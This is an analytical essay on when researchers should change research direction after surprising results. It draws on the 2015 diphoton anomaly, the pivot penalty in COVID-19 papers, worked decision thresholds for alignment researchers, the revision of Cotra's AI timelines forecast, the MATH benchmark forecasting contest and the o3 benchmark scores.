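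The theorists' first defence is that each paper took little work. Most of them already knew how to add a particle to the Standard Model and work out its consequences. Schmidt-Hoberg (2016), in *Particle physics going 'gaga'*, a talk from that February, called it "almost too simple to write down a working model". Some theorists also acknowledged that the excess might be a statistical fluctuation. Franceschini and colleagues said so in their introduction. Their co-author McCullough (2016), in *The Di-Photon-Excess at 750 GeV*, listed a fluctuation first among the possible explanations, then discussed the others because "my job is to speculate".

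A real particle would also have been, in Strumia's view, the main discovery in 30 years. And there was a precedent, since a similar hint that physicists saw in photon pairs in 2011 turned out to be the Higgs boson.

Some of the theory was useful before August. Theorists worked out that a particle decaying into two photons should usually also decay into a photon and a Z boson, which gave experimenters something else to check. CMS looked for those pairs early in 2016 and found no excess. But the first few papers could provide most of this guidance, and the hundreds that followed seem to have added little.

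Physicists disagreed about who was at fault. In a post a week before the Chicago announcement, Falkowski (Resonaances, 2016) contrasted the bump with OPERA and BICEP2, where the experimenters had made embarrassing errors. This time the experimenters had played down the anomaly, and he thought the theorists had "some explaining to do". Dorigo told Commissariat (2016), in *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump*, that theorists should have known better. On his own blog he was more lenient towards them and put more of the responsibility on experimenters like himself, who had drawn attention to the bump by saving it for the end of their December talks. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit had guessed in March that the bump would disappear, given the long history of such bumps.

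### A quick paper and a change of agenda

A rough calculation helps to separate these complaints. Suppose a month of a theorist's ordinary research is worth 1 and the probability that the particle exists is 7%, as above. The other values here are invented. A quick paper takes a month and is worth nothing if there is no particle. If there is one, an early paper that helps experimenters decide where to look might be worth 30, so its expected value is 0.07 × 30 = 2.1, about twice that of a month of ordinary research. A late paper that mostly repeats others might be worth 5, which gives an expected value of only 0.35. To match a month of ordinary research, a paper would have to be worth about 14 if the particle exists.

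Now suppose the theorist has written the early paper and is considering leaving an existing research programme in December to work full time on the new particle. The theorist could instead wait for the summer's data and switch in August if the evidence for the particle holds up. Switching in December therefore gains only an eight-month head start, worth perhaps 20 months of ordinary research if the particle is real. If it isn't, the theorist loses eight months of ordinary research and perhaps another four getting back into the old subject. With a 7% probability that the particle is real, the expected gain is 0.07 × 20 − 0.93 × 12 = −9.8 months. Switching early is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 37.5%, and even Fowlie's higher ratio raises an initial probability of 1% to only 29%.

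Writing a quick paper about an anomaly can be a good bet even when changing a research programme on the same evidence is a bad one. The subjects who bet on the colour of the next ball could only stay or switch, but a theorist could first make a small bet by writing a paper. The paper counts show how many theorists did this but not how many changed their long-term plans, so 500 papers are weaker evidence that the field misdirected its research than they first appear.

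For an alignment researcher, a small bet might be spending a week running an existing monitoring method on a surprising new model. A large bet would be retraining in another subfield, which also carries the pivot penalty. Deciding whether to wait is harder in AI than it was for the physicists, who knew in December that a much larger dataset would probably settle the question by the summer. AI researchers seldom have a date like that, but they can decide in advance which later result would justify the large bet, such as a second developer's model doing equally well on a different kind of task, and keep their first bet small until they see it.

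## COVID-19 research and the cost of changing direction

Unlike the physicists in 2015, who couldn't be sure their particle existed, scientists in early 2020 had a clear reason to change direction, because COVID-19 had changed which research the world needed most. They published about 95,500 papers on it that year. The pandemic therefore gives an idea of the downsides of changing direction even when the reason is good.

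In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Nature, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured the pivot penalty, the fall in a paper's impact as its authors move away from their earlier work. They found it in COVID-19 papers too.

### Measuring a pivot

The measure compares the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author cited over the previous three years. Let *v* be the list of how often the author's earlier papers cited each journal, and *w* the same list for the new paper. Then

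$$\text{pivot size} = 1 - \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

Pivot size is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the new paper's citation counts for each journal and those of the author's recent papers. It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose an author's recent papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and the new paper cites B three times and a new journal, C, four times. The similarity is (40 × 3) / (50 × 5) = 0.48, so the pivot size is 0.52. If a paper has several authors, its pivot size is the average of the values calculated for each author.

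Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate pivots of different sizes. One had worked on the mathematics of urban crime and then wrote about forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95. Another had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza and moved to a COVID-19 vaccine candidate (0.51). The third had already worked on the related MERS coronavirus in camels and wrote about a type of cell that makes the new virus easier to isolate (0.18).

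The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year, so the baseline rate is 5%. The rate was 7.4% among papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% among those with the largest. The penalty appeared in 143 of 153 fields and in 1.7 million US patents, and in most fields it has grown steeper over time.

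These rates leave out work that never reached a journal. Hill and colleagues followed about a million preprints from 2015 to 2018 and found that journals eventually published nearly all of those with the smallest pivots, but only two-thirds of those with the largest.

Part of the gap arises because researchers who change direction differ from those who don't. Among papers from 2010, a linear fit puts the chance of high impact 7.8 percentage points lower at a pivot size of 1 than at 0. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with that researcher's other papers, the difference shrank to 5.3 points. In another sample, limited to researchers with several papers in the same field and journal, it shrank from 7.5 points to 4.1. Differences between researchers therefore account for about a third to nearly half of the gap. The smaller, within-researcher figure is more relevant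 to an alignment researcher who is thinking of moving, because it compares papers by the same person.

### What happened to COVID-19 papers

The median pivot size was 0.82 for COVID-19 papers, against 0.60 for other work. In about four-fifths of fields, researchers who wrote about COVID-19 had longer careers and better citation records than colleagues who didn't. They also worked in teams 28% larger than was usual in their fields, often with new collaborators.

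COVID-19 papers attracted more citations overall than other papers, but they did worse the further their authors had moved from their earlier research. The subject raised citations for everyone who wrote about it, while people who already knew about coronaviruses kept an advantage over those who came from fields such as crime statistics. Because papers from 2020 had had little time to collect citations, Hill and colleagues rated each one by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become high-impact. The penalty for moving further persisted in large and small teams, with or without new co-authors, and with or without a grant.

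The penalty was less consistent across fields for COVID-19 papers, though. Larger pivots went with lower impact in only 59.5% of the 111 fields with enough COVID-19 papers to check, compared with 89.5% of fields for other papers from 2020. Some of those 111 fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so chance explains part of the difference. Newcomers may also lose less when the subject is new, since nobody had studied this virus before. If so, an alignment researcher would lose less by moving to a problem that a new AI system has just created than to one that other people have studied for a decade.

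### When the old area loses its value

A surprising AI result can draw researchers towards a new subject, as the pandemic did, but it can also push them away from an old one by showing that a method they rely on doesn't work. Hill and colleagues studied a similar push using 13,455 retracted papers. They followed researchers who had cited one of these papers before its retraction but hadn't written it, and compared them with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

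After the retraction, researchers who had cited the retracted paper more than once moved further from their earlier work, increasing their pivot size by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their rate of high-impact papers fell by 0.7 percentage points. Both changes were smaller among those who had cited it at least once (0.025 and 0.4 percentage points). These researchers didn't choose when the retraction happened, which makes it harder to argue that people pivot when they have already run out of good ideas.

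But the fall is too large for the pivots alone to explain.

If the within-researcher figure of 5.3 points per unit of pivot is right, an extra 0.037 of pivot should have lowered these researchers' high-impact rate by about 0.2 points, but it fell by 0.7. Either a forced move does more harm than a chosen one, or the retraction also hurt them in other ways, for example by making readers wary of everything near the discredited work. A smaller test in psychology points towards the second explanation. Hill and colleagues studied 843 researchers who had relied on findings that later failed to replicate. Their pivots grew by only 0.014, but their high-impact rate fell by 1.5 points. If the pivots had caused the whole fall, a full pivot would lower the chance of a high-impact paper by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. That estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that the researchers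 suffered from the collapse of the area as well as from leaving it, so they might have done just as badly if they had stayed.

### Whether the penalty measures the right thing

Citations measure how much other researchers used a paper, which can differ from its value to society. A modest paper that helps a hospital reduce infections may be worth more than a famous one on an obscure protein. Nature's *Researchers who 'pivot' into new fields should not be given a citation penalty* (2025), an editorial about the study, argued that the pandemic had shown the value of changing direction and that science should reward it. Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern outside academic citations. Patents cited high-pivot papers less often, and among patents that belonged to listed companies, those with larger pivots raised the company's share price less. But neither measure captures benefits to public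 health, and neither would capture a reduction in the risk from AI. If the new problem matters ten times as much as the old one, a paper on it can be a better use of a year even with a third of the chance of high impact.

Another possibility is that distant papers are just as good and readers treat them unfairly. Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025), an opinion piece by a scientist who has worked outside his original field, presents the study as evidence of bias against people who explore. The comparison of papers by the same author in the same journal helps test this, because the same editors had accepted both papers. The penalty was about a quarter smaller there than when papers by the same author were compared regardless of journal, so where papers appear doesn't explain most of it. Readers may still overlook papers by authors they don't know.

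Changing field seems to set people back somewhat even when they have no reputation to lose. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large university. Applicants who wanted to change field had slightly lower grades to begin with, but even among applicants with similar records, the average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Once enrolled, pivoters mostly lost time, graduating at a rate 10.7% lower at any given point, but they published as much as other students and attracted as many citations. Kyle Myers of Harvard found that funders have to offer scientists a lot of money to get them to change direction, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

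Comparing researchers with themselves removes lasting differences such as talent, but it can't show why they moved when they did. An Zeng, who studies scientific careers at Beijing Normal University, asked in Physics Today whether scientists switch because they already have an exciting idea in the other field, or switch first and then look for one. If most had the idea first, someone who moves only because of a headline should expect to do worse than the average scientist who switches.

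The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of an earlier version of the study. According to Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, the evaluator was concerned that the rewards for a pivot might come late, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that journals might be a poor stand-in for fields. The evaluator also thought the study had said too little about the benefits of pivoting.

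Hill and colleagues address the worry about timing fairly well, since they find a similar penalty whether they count citations over two, five or ten years. The penalty also remains when they classify references by field instead of by journal. Changing preferences are harder to rule out, although comparing papers only with others from the same field and year removes part of the problem. The concern about benefits remains because high-pivot papers more often combine journals that other scientists seldom cite together, and a new combination may help a field in ways that the paper's citation count doesn't measure.

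The measure can also overstate how much AI researchers pivot. Computer scientists publish largely at conferences, and databases treat each year's conference as a new journal, so a researcher who never changes subject can appear to pivot every year. Three small areas of computing were among the ten fields where larger pivots were associated with higher impact, but the larger areas of computing showed the usual penalty. It is reasonable to assume that alignment researchers face a similar penalty, though the exact percentages may not carry over.

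### How sure a researcher should be before moving

The penalty is a reason not to switch for only a slight preference for the new work. How much stronger the preference should be depends on how long the researcher has left to make up the loss. Here is a simple example with invented numbers.

An alignment researcher's current agenda yields 1 unit of useful work a year. A surprising result points to another agenda, which would yield 2 a year if the surprise is a real trend break and 0.5 if it isn't. Call the probability of a real break *p*. Moving costs a full year of output, and the researcher cannot go back. If the work can matter for five more years, staying yields 5. Moving leaves four productive years:

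$$4 \times [\,2p + 0.5(1-p)\,] = 2 + 6p$$

This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.5. With three years left, the threshold rises to 0.67. With two years left, the researcher has only one productive year after moving. That year yields at most 2, the same as staying, so moving is never better, however strong the evidence.

The yields must be those this researcher would achieve, not a specialist's. If the pivot penalty cuts both of the new agenda's possible yields by a quarter, to 1.5 and 0.375, the five-year threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

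A surprise about AI progress can make a new agenda more attractive, but it can also mean that researchers have less time to make up for the time spent learning it. Suppose a real break would mean only three useful years instead of five. If the break is real, moving now yields 4 and staying yields 3, a gain of 1. If it isn't, moving yields 2 and staying yields 5, a loss of 3. The researcher then needs to be 75% sure that the break is real to justify moving.

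### The value of waiting

So far the researcher has had to choose between moving now and never moving. Often they can wait for more evidence, as the theorists of 2015 could have waited for the summer's data. In the case with five years left, suppose that evidence due in six months will settle whether the break is real.

If the break is real, a researcher who waits does half a year of the old work, spends a year retraining and then has three and a half years at 2, for a total of 7.5. Moving at once would have yielded 8. If the break isn't real, the researcher who waited simply stays and gets 5, while the one who moved gets 2. Moving at once therefore gains 0.5 or loses 3, and it beats waiting only if

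$$0.5\,p > 3(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

For a researcher who is 60% sure of a break, staying for good yields 5, moving now yields 5.6 on average, and waiting six months yields 6.5. Moving now is therefore better than never moving, but worse than waiting. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, three independent results left a researcher 75% sure of a break. With these numbers, that researcher should still wait six months. A fourth such result would make them 90% sure, and they should then move.

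Waiting is worth less when the evidence will take longer to arrive. The threshold for moving at once is 0.75 if the answer will take a year and 0.6 if it will take two. It returns to 0.5 if the answer will take three years, because by then it would be too late to benefit from it. The threshold also falls if the evidence is imperfect. If the evidence will arrive in six months but point the right way only 80% of the time, the threshold is about 0.71. Most evidence about AI progress is imperfect in this way, so 0.86 is best treated as an upper limit for this example.

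### Moves that are quick or reversible

Two of the assumptions may be too pessimistic. AI tools might cut the year of retraining to, say, three months, and the researcher might be able to return to the old agenda if the surprise turns out to be a false alarm.

Faster retraining makes a large difference to whether moving beats staying for good. With five years left the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.37. With two years left, moving used to be pointless, and now it is worthwhile above 0.43. But faster retraining hardly affects the choice between moving now and waiting six months for a decisive answer, as these thresholds show:

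| Time to retrain | Cannot return | Can return at no extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Three months | 0.84 | 0.43 |

Most of the loss from a mistaken move comes from the years spent on an agenda that yields half as much as the old one. Quicker learning doesn't reduce those years, but being able to return to the old work removes nearly all of them. Someone who starts retraining now and finds out in six months that the break was illusory loses only half a year. If returning takes another six months, the threshold for a one-year retraining is 0.67, still well below 0.86.

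Changing fields may have become easier. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong et al., 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in or near biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. The average pivot also grew, mainly among established scientists. The study can't show that AI tools caused these changes. Scientists whose writing looked AI-assisted were already more exploratory before the tools existed, although the gap has widened since. It is also too early to judge the quality of the new papers, so nobody yet knows whether the pivot penalty has shrunk.

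*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who had worked unaided, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Some ways of using the assistant preserved learning. Learning one library is also much narrower than learning a research field, and a researcher may not need to master every tool that an AI system can operate for them. Still, alignment researchers often have to judge whether an AI system's work is sound, so a shortcut that weakens their ability to spot errors would do more harm than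 good.

The time AI saves a researcher who changes direction probably also depends on the new field. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) builds on a distinction between tasks that AI opens to non-specialists, such as data analysis in the social sciences, and tasks where it mainly helps people with deep expertise, such as theoretical physics. On that view, a researcher could now move into experiments on monitoring more quickly than into learning theory, though the distinction may fade as AI systems get better at mathematics. Bianchini and Coroama also found, in about 117,000 PLOS ONE papers, that newly formed teams had changed how they divide their work since late 2022, while teams whose members had all worked together before had changed much less. A researcher who brings the same colleagues along may therefore save less time than one who joins a new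 group.

Whether a researcher can go back depends largely on employers and funders. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, interviewed 21 biomedical researchers, several of whom mentioned institutions that had abruptly reassigned malaria researchers to COVID-19. Many of the interviewees who had changed direction could do so because their funding was flexible. One compared some funders to trains, which can only go where the track leads, and others to jeeps. If an alignment funder lets a grantee try another agenda for six months and keeps the old project open, the threshold in this example falls from 0.86 to about 0.5, even though no one learns faster.

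## AI forecasts that moved too slowly, 2020 to 2022

People who forecast AI progress in the early 2020s mostly made the opposite mistake from the theorists of 2015, who had made too much of a weak signal. AI systems kept beating their forecasts, but the forecasters shortened their timelines by less than later evidence called for. Two cases are well documented: a long report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and a contest to predict how well AI systems would do on mathematics problems.

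### How the biological anchors report worked

Cotra posted a draft of the report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* in September 2020. It forecasts when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, at 20% to 30% a year. Cotra explained the method on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021.

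She began by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using the human brain as a guide. If each synapse fires about once a second, and does the work of one to ten arithmetic operations when it fires, the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, mainly because things people design tend to be less efficient than things that evolved. (An eye is smaller and cheaper to make than a camera, and it captures more detail.)

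The computation needed to train such a model depends on how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. The report's estimate is around 10^31 operations if feedback comes quickly and around 10^38 if it is very slow, with a third estimate in between. Three more "anchors" are based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up, the amount of information in the human genome, and all the computation that animal brains have performed during evolution. Cotra weighted the six and combined them into one estimate, which covered about 22 orders of magnitude. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train.

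She then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend on a single training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. The forecast date is when a developer can first afford the required computation. Her median was about 2050, and she put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%.

### The input that was most wrong

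Alexander (2026) reviews the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concludes that most of the report's odd-looking assumptions have held up. AI has improved mainly through more computation, and the anchors averaged out to something reasonable. The error was in the growth rate of "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In the model, it grew 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Alexander takes these figures from a 2025 check by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

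A simple formula gives a sense of how much this matters:

$$\text{years needed} = \frac{\log(\text{computation required} \div \text{computation available})}{\log(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

Alexander puts the gap AI had to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold annual growth, that takes 21.6 years from 2020, which gives 2042. At 10.7-fold, it takes 11.7 years, which gives 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 2033, so that input accounts for nearly all of the difference. (Growth eventually slows in Cotra's own model, which is partly why her median was later than 2042.) Crox did the calculation properly, using a 2023 extension of the model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

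Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown, and wrote in her report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

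### The revision of 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, an update with a likelihood ratio of about 3. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, and only in small part to events.

She listed seven reasons, roughly in order of importance. The first was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. Surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks came sixth, and she wasn't sure how much weight to give it. The last was a correction to the 2020 price of computation, which the report had overestimated nearly tenfold. At 3.6-fold annual growth,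 that error amounts to less than two years of growth.

Some evidence pointed towards longer timelines. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Cotra was surprised that companies hadn't made more commercial use of language models, and took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than she had thought.

She also described a reason she might be updating too slowly. The more she changed her forecast, the less reasonable her old one would look, so she was tempted to hold out some hope that the old one was right. Her social circle pushed her the other way, since most people around her already believed in short timelines.

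A jump from 15% to 35% can be consistent with good reasoning. Today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs you might hold tomorrow, weighted by their probability, so someone at 15% can give a future rise to 35% a chance of up to 43%. But the revision was still too small by the standards of later forecasts. Alexander describes current medians as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, wrote in late 2025 that he saw a greater than 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2031. Cotra has continued to be surprised in the same direction, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that her January forecast of this year's time horizons looked too conservative by early March.

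### The contest on MATH

In 2021, the Berkeley machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used funding from Open Philanthropy to commission forecasts of the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the record was then 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. The forecasters expected a score of just over 50% on MATH by 2025, which Steinhardt thought was too high.

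Forecasters predicted that the best AI accuracy in June 2022 would be 12.7% on the MATH benchmark and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual results were 50.3% and 67.5%. Video action recognition improved slightly faster than forecast, while image classifiers' resistance to deliberately altered images improved slightly more slowly.

The MATH record at the deadline came from a single system, Google's Minerva, whose score was published that same day. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. The size of the one-year error was therefore partly luck. The forecast was still too slow overall, because a score the forecasters had expected in 2025 arrived three years early.

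Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been right and the benchmarks independent, that would happen about 5% of the time. MATH and MMLU both measure language models, so the true chance is somewhat higher, but the MATH result was so far into the tail of the forecast that bad luck is a poor explanation. Low stakes were not the main problem either. The average prize was about $20 per question, but Steinhardt had paid a separate group with a good record about $2,500 to forecast MATH in 2026, and the 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

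Some forecasters did much better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his July 2022 predictions along with other people's. The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at his 66th percentile. The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. The contest's original forecasters on the platform Hypermind did well on MATH but again put MMLU far too low, even though they had an extra month of information and Steinhardt had already published his argument that their median was too low.

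Steinhardt had listed the likely sources of improvement in advance, such as larger models and better ways of getting them to reason in steps. Most of those he named did contribute, though he missed that later models would also train on more data. He later said that MATH had surprised nearly everyone, and that the better forecasters adjusted quickly and were mostly well calibrated afterwards. The Hypermind forecasters' second miss looks more like what system neglect would produce when change is common and signals are clear.

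### Did the late forecasts misdirect money?

Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy's decisions depended mainly on whether there was a plausible chance, of at least 10%, that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. If so, it made sense to spend more on AI risk and to bet on particular companies and kinds of AI. If she had found no plausible route to it within 30 years, the foundation would have leaned towards slower investments, such as working with high school students and trying to influence political parties.

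Cotra's 15% for 2036 was already past that threshold, so the rise to 35% gave the foundation little reason to change course. In her 2022 update, she wrote that her own career choices looked at least as good as before. In theory AI risk now deserved a larger share of the money, but a shortage of people to find and evaluate grants was limiting spending. She expected the main effect to be speaking more forcefully about urgency when recruiting.

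The update's new view of which AI capabilities would arrive first mattered more for research agendas than its new date did. If AI systems can automate AI research before they can do most other jobs, there may be a few months when fairly limited systems could do a great deal of alignment research. One reader of the update argued that this made it more important to make AI research tools honest and transparent, and that argument holds whether the median forecast is 2040 or 2050.

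Yudkowsky takes a much harsher view of the same years. He helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sought grants from Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) charged that two badly reasoned beliefs had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding before ChatGPT: that human-level AI was probably more than 30 years away, and that it had less than a 10% chance of ruining humanity. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's report and Carlsmith's 5% estimate of catastrophe represented the views behind funding decisions. He knew that some staff privately disagreed, but asked for evidence that their views had ever directed substantial money or publicity.

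Several people tried to supply it in the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought that most of the foundation's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than those figures, because staff believed they could do more good there. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that a probability above 10% within 20 years mattered to how highly he ranked AI risk.

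Karnofsky replied that he had spent a lot of time thinking about what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years were left. He thinks good decisions don't require good forecasts, just as a trader can hedge well without forecasting a share's exact price. He said people with the shortest timelines had mostly wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, which he thinks would have been worse.

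Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, accepted Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs but doubted that they had much effect on its technical grants. When Shah worked at a Berkeley research centre that the foundation funded, an employee of the foundation refused to give an opinion on a question so that grantees wouldn't adapt their views to the funder's.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that a funder that says AI is probably decades away, but pays for some papers just in case, will attract researchers who sense what the funder wants to hear. He compared such a funder to an expensively dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells passengers there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week.

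The replies seem stronger to me on technical grants, because a funder whose median forecast is 2050 can still spend most of its money preparing for AI by 2035. But they are largely the recollections of people who, like Yudkowsky, have a stake in the answer, and nobody went through the grants one by one. The charge about publicity is harder to dismiss. One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the foundation, who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared drawing others into building AI. If such secrecy was common, outsiders saw a later forecast than some insiders believed.

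That could have mattered to individual researchers even if it didn't matter to the foundation. Suppose a researcher would have chosen a quicker project if they thought transformative AI was more than 25% likely by 2036. If they relied on Cotra's published numbers, their estimate would have been below that threshold in 2020 and above it in 2022.

### How much of the error was visible in 2020

"Underreaction" implies that the evidence at the time justified a larger change. Nobody can say yet whether that was true of Cotra's 2050 median. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that Cotra had forecast a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and put his own median for that at around 2045. But her growth rates can be checked now, as can any forecasts that had deadlines.

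GPT-3, the usual example of a warning that people ignored, may have justified only a small change to Cotra's forecast but a large one to those of sceptics. OpenAI released it in mid-2020, about a month before Cotra finished most of her work on the report. It was largely a scaled-up version of GPT-2, and it could often learn a new task from a few examples, which suggested that scale alone would take AI a long way. The report already gave an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually produce transformative AI. Raising that to 100% would have multiplied her probability for 2036 by at most 1.25, from 15% to about 19%. Someone who had given scaling a 20% chance could have had reason to multiply theirs by as much as five.

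The evidence on algorithms is harder to reconcile with her forecast. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate of 68% a year without reducing it, the simple calculation above would have given 2038 instead of 2042, a little over a third of the way to 2032. Hernandez and Brown also reported faster gains for some language systems, as a reader of the 2022 update noted. The available evidence therefore supported an earlier date, but none of it clearly supported a rate of 200% a year.

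Cotra's range was a bigger problem than her median. According to Alexander, her report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. He cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had objected that the model used single values for uncertain quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled adjusting the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally easily, people are choosing inputs to suit their intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Either way, users of a model that could produce both dates should have put substantial probability on 2030.

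People who did better are easy to find, but some would have done so by chance. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, reported that eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute wrote down their timelines in 2017. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034. According to William MacAskill, leading safety researchers also argued in 2017 for timelines of five years. They were right about the importance of scale but wrong about the date. Yudkowsky himself guessed in a December 2022 tweet that human-level AI would take "surprisingly long from here". One reply to his post quoted that tweet against him.

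If Cotra's revision came mostly from further thought, much of her reasoning was available in 2020, and waiting for a more dramatic result would not have helped her find it. *Updating my AI timelines*, written by another forecaster after ChatGPT appeared, describes a similar revision. It attributes the change to the author's earlier ignorance, not to any major new ability in the model. The author had already built a forecast of human-level language models by 2030 but hadn't trusted it.

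The superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on global risks had less of an excuse. In the first round, their 95th percentile for the record score on the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%, even though Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt acknowledges that some may not have had time to take Minerva into account, and they later raised the forecast. But they also expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million. In a report two years earlier, Cotra had forecast runs costing $1 billion by 2025.

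## The o3 and GPT-5 surprises of December 2024 and August 2025

After forecasters had underestimated AI progress for several years, many people in AI safety were ready to react faster to the next surprise. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored far higher than earlier models on two hard benchmarks, and many people shortened their timelines. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and timelines lengthened again.

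### What was new about o3

OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first "reasoning models". During training, a reasoning model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The finished model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question, so OpenAI could raise scores by spending more computation on each answer, as well as by training a better model.

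One of the two benchmarks was ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that most people find easy. GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Each attempt used about 55,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The 1,024-attempt setup used 172 times as much computation, so each doubling added only about 1.6 points on average. It cost roughly $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the six-attempt setup and $5 for paying a person. The report said that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

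The other benchmark was FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. The highest score rose from about 2% to just over 25%.

Some reasons for caution were public from the start. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. Many low-compute programs from a contest on the same benchmark could, when combined, already score 81% on another hidden set of puzzles. ARC Prize also expected o3 to score below 30% on the benchmark's next version. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that all FrontierMath problems have answers that are easy to grade, such as an integer, so a high score need not mean that a model can write proofs.

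### The released model scored lower

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and outside testers got much lower scores.

| Benchmark | Announced in December 2024 | Released model in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% |
| FrontierMath | just over 25% | about 10% |

The two April figures for ARC-AGI-1 come from o3's low and medium reasoning settings, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains. Neither setting reached 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. The released model used less computation for each answer, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and had not trained it directly on the ARC puzzles.

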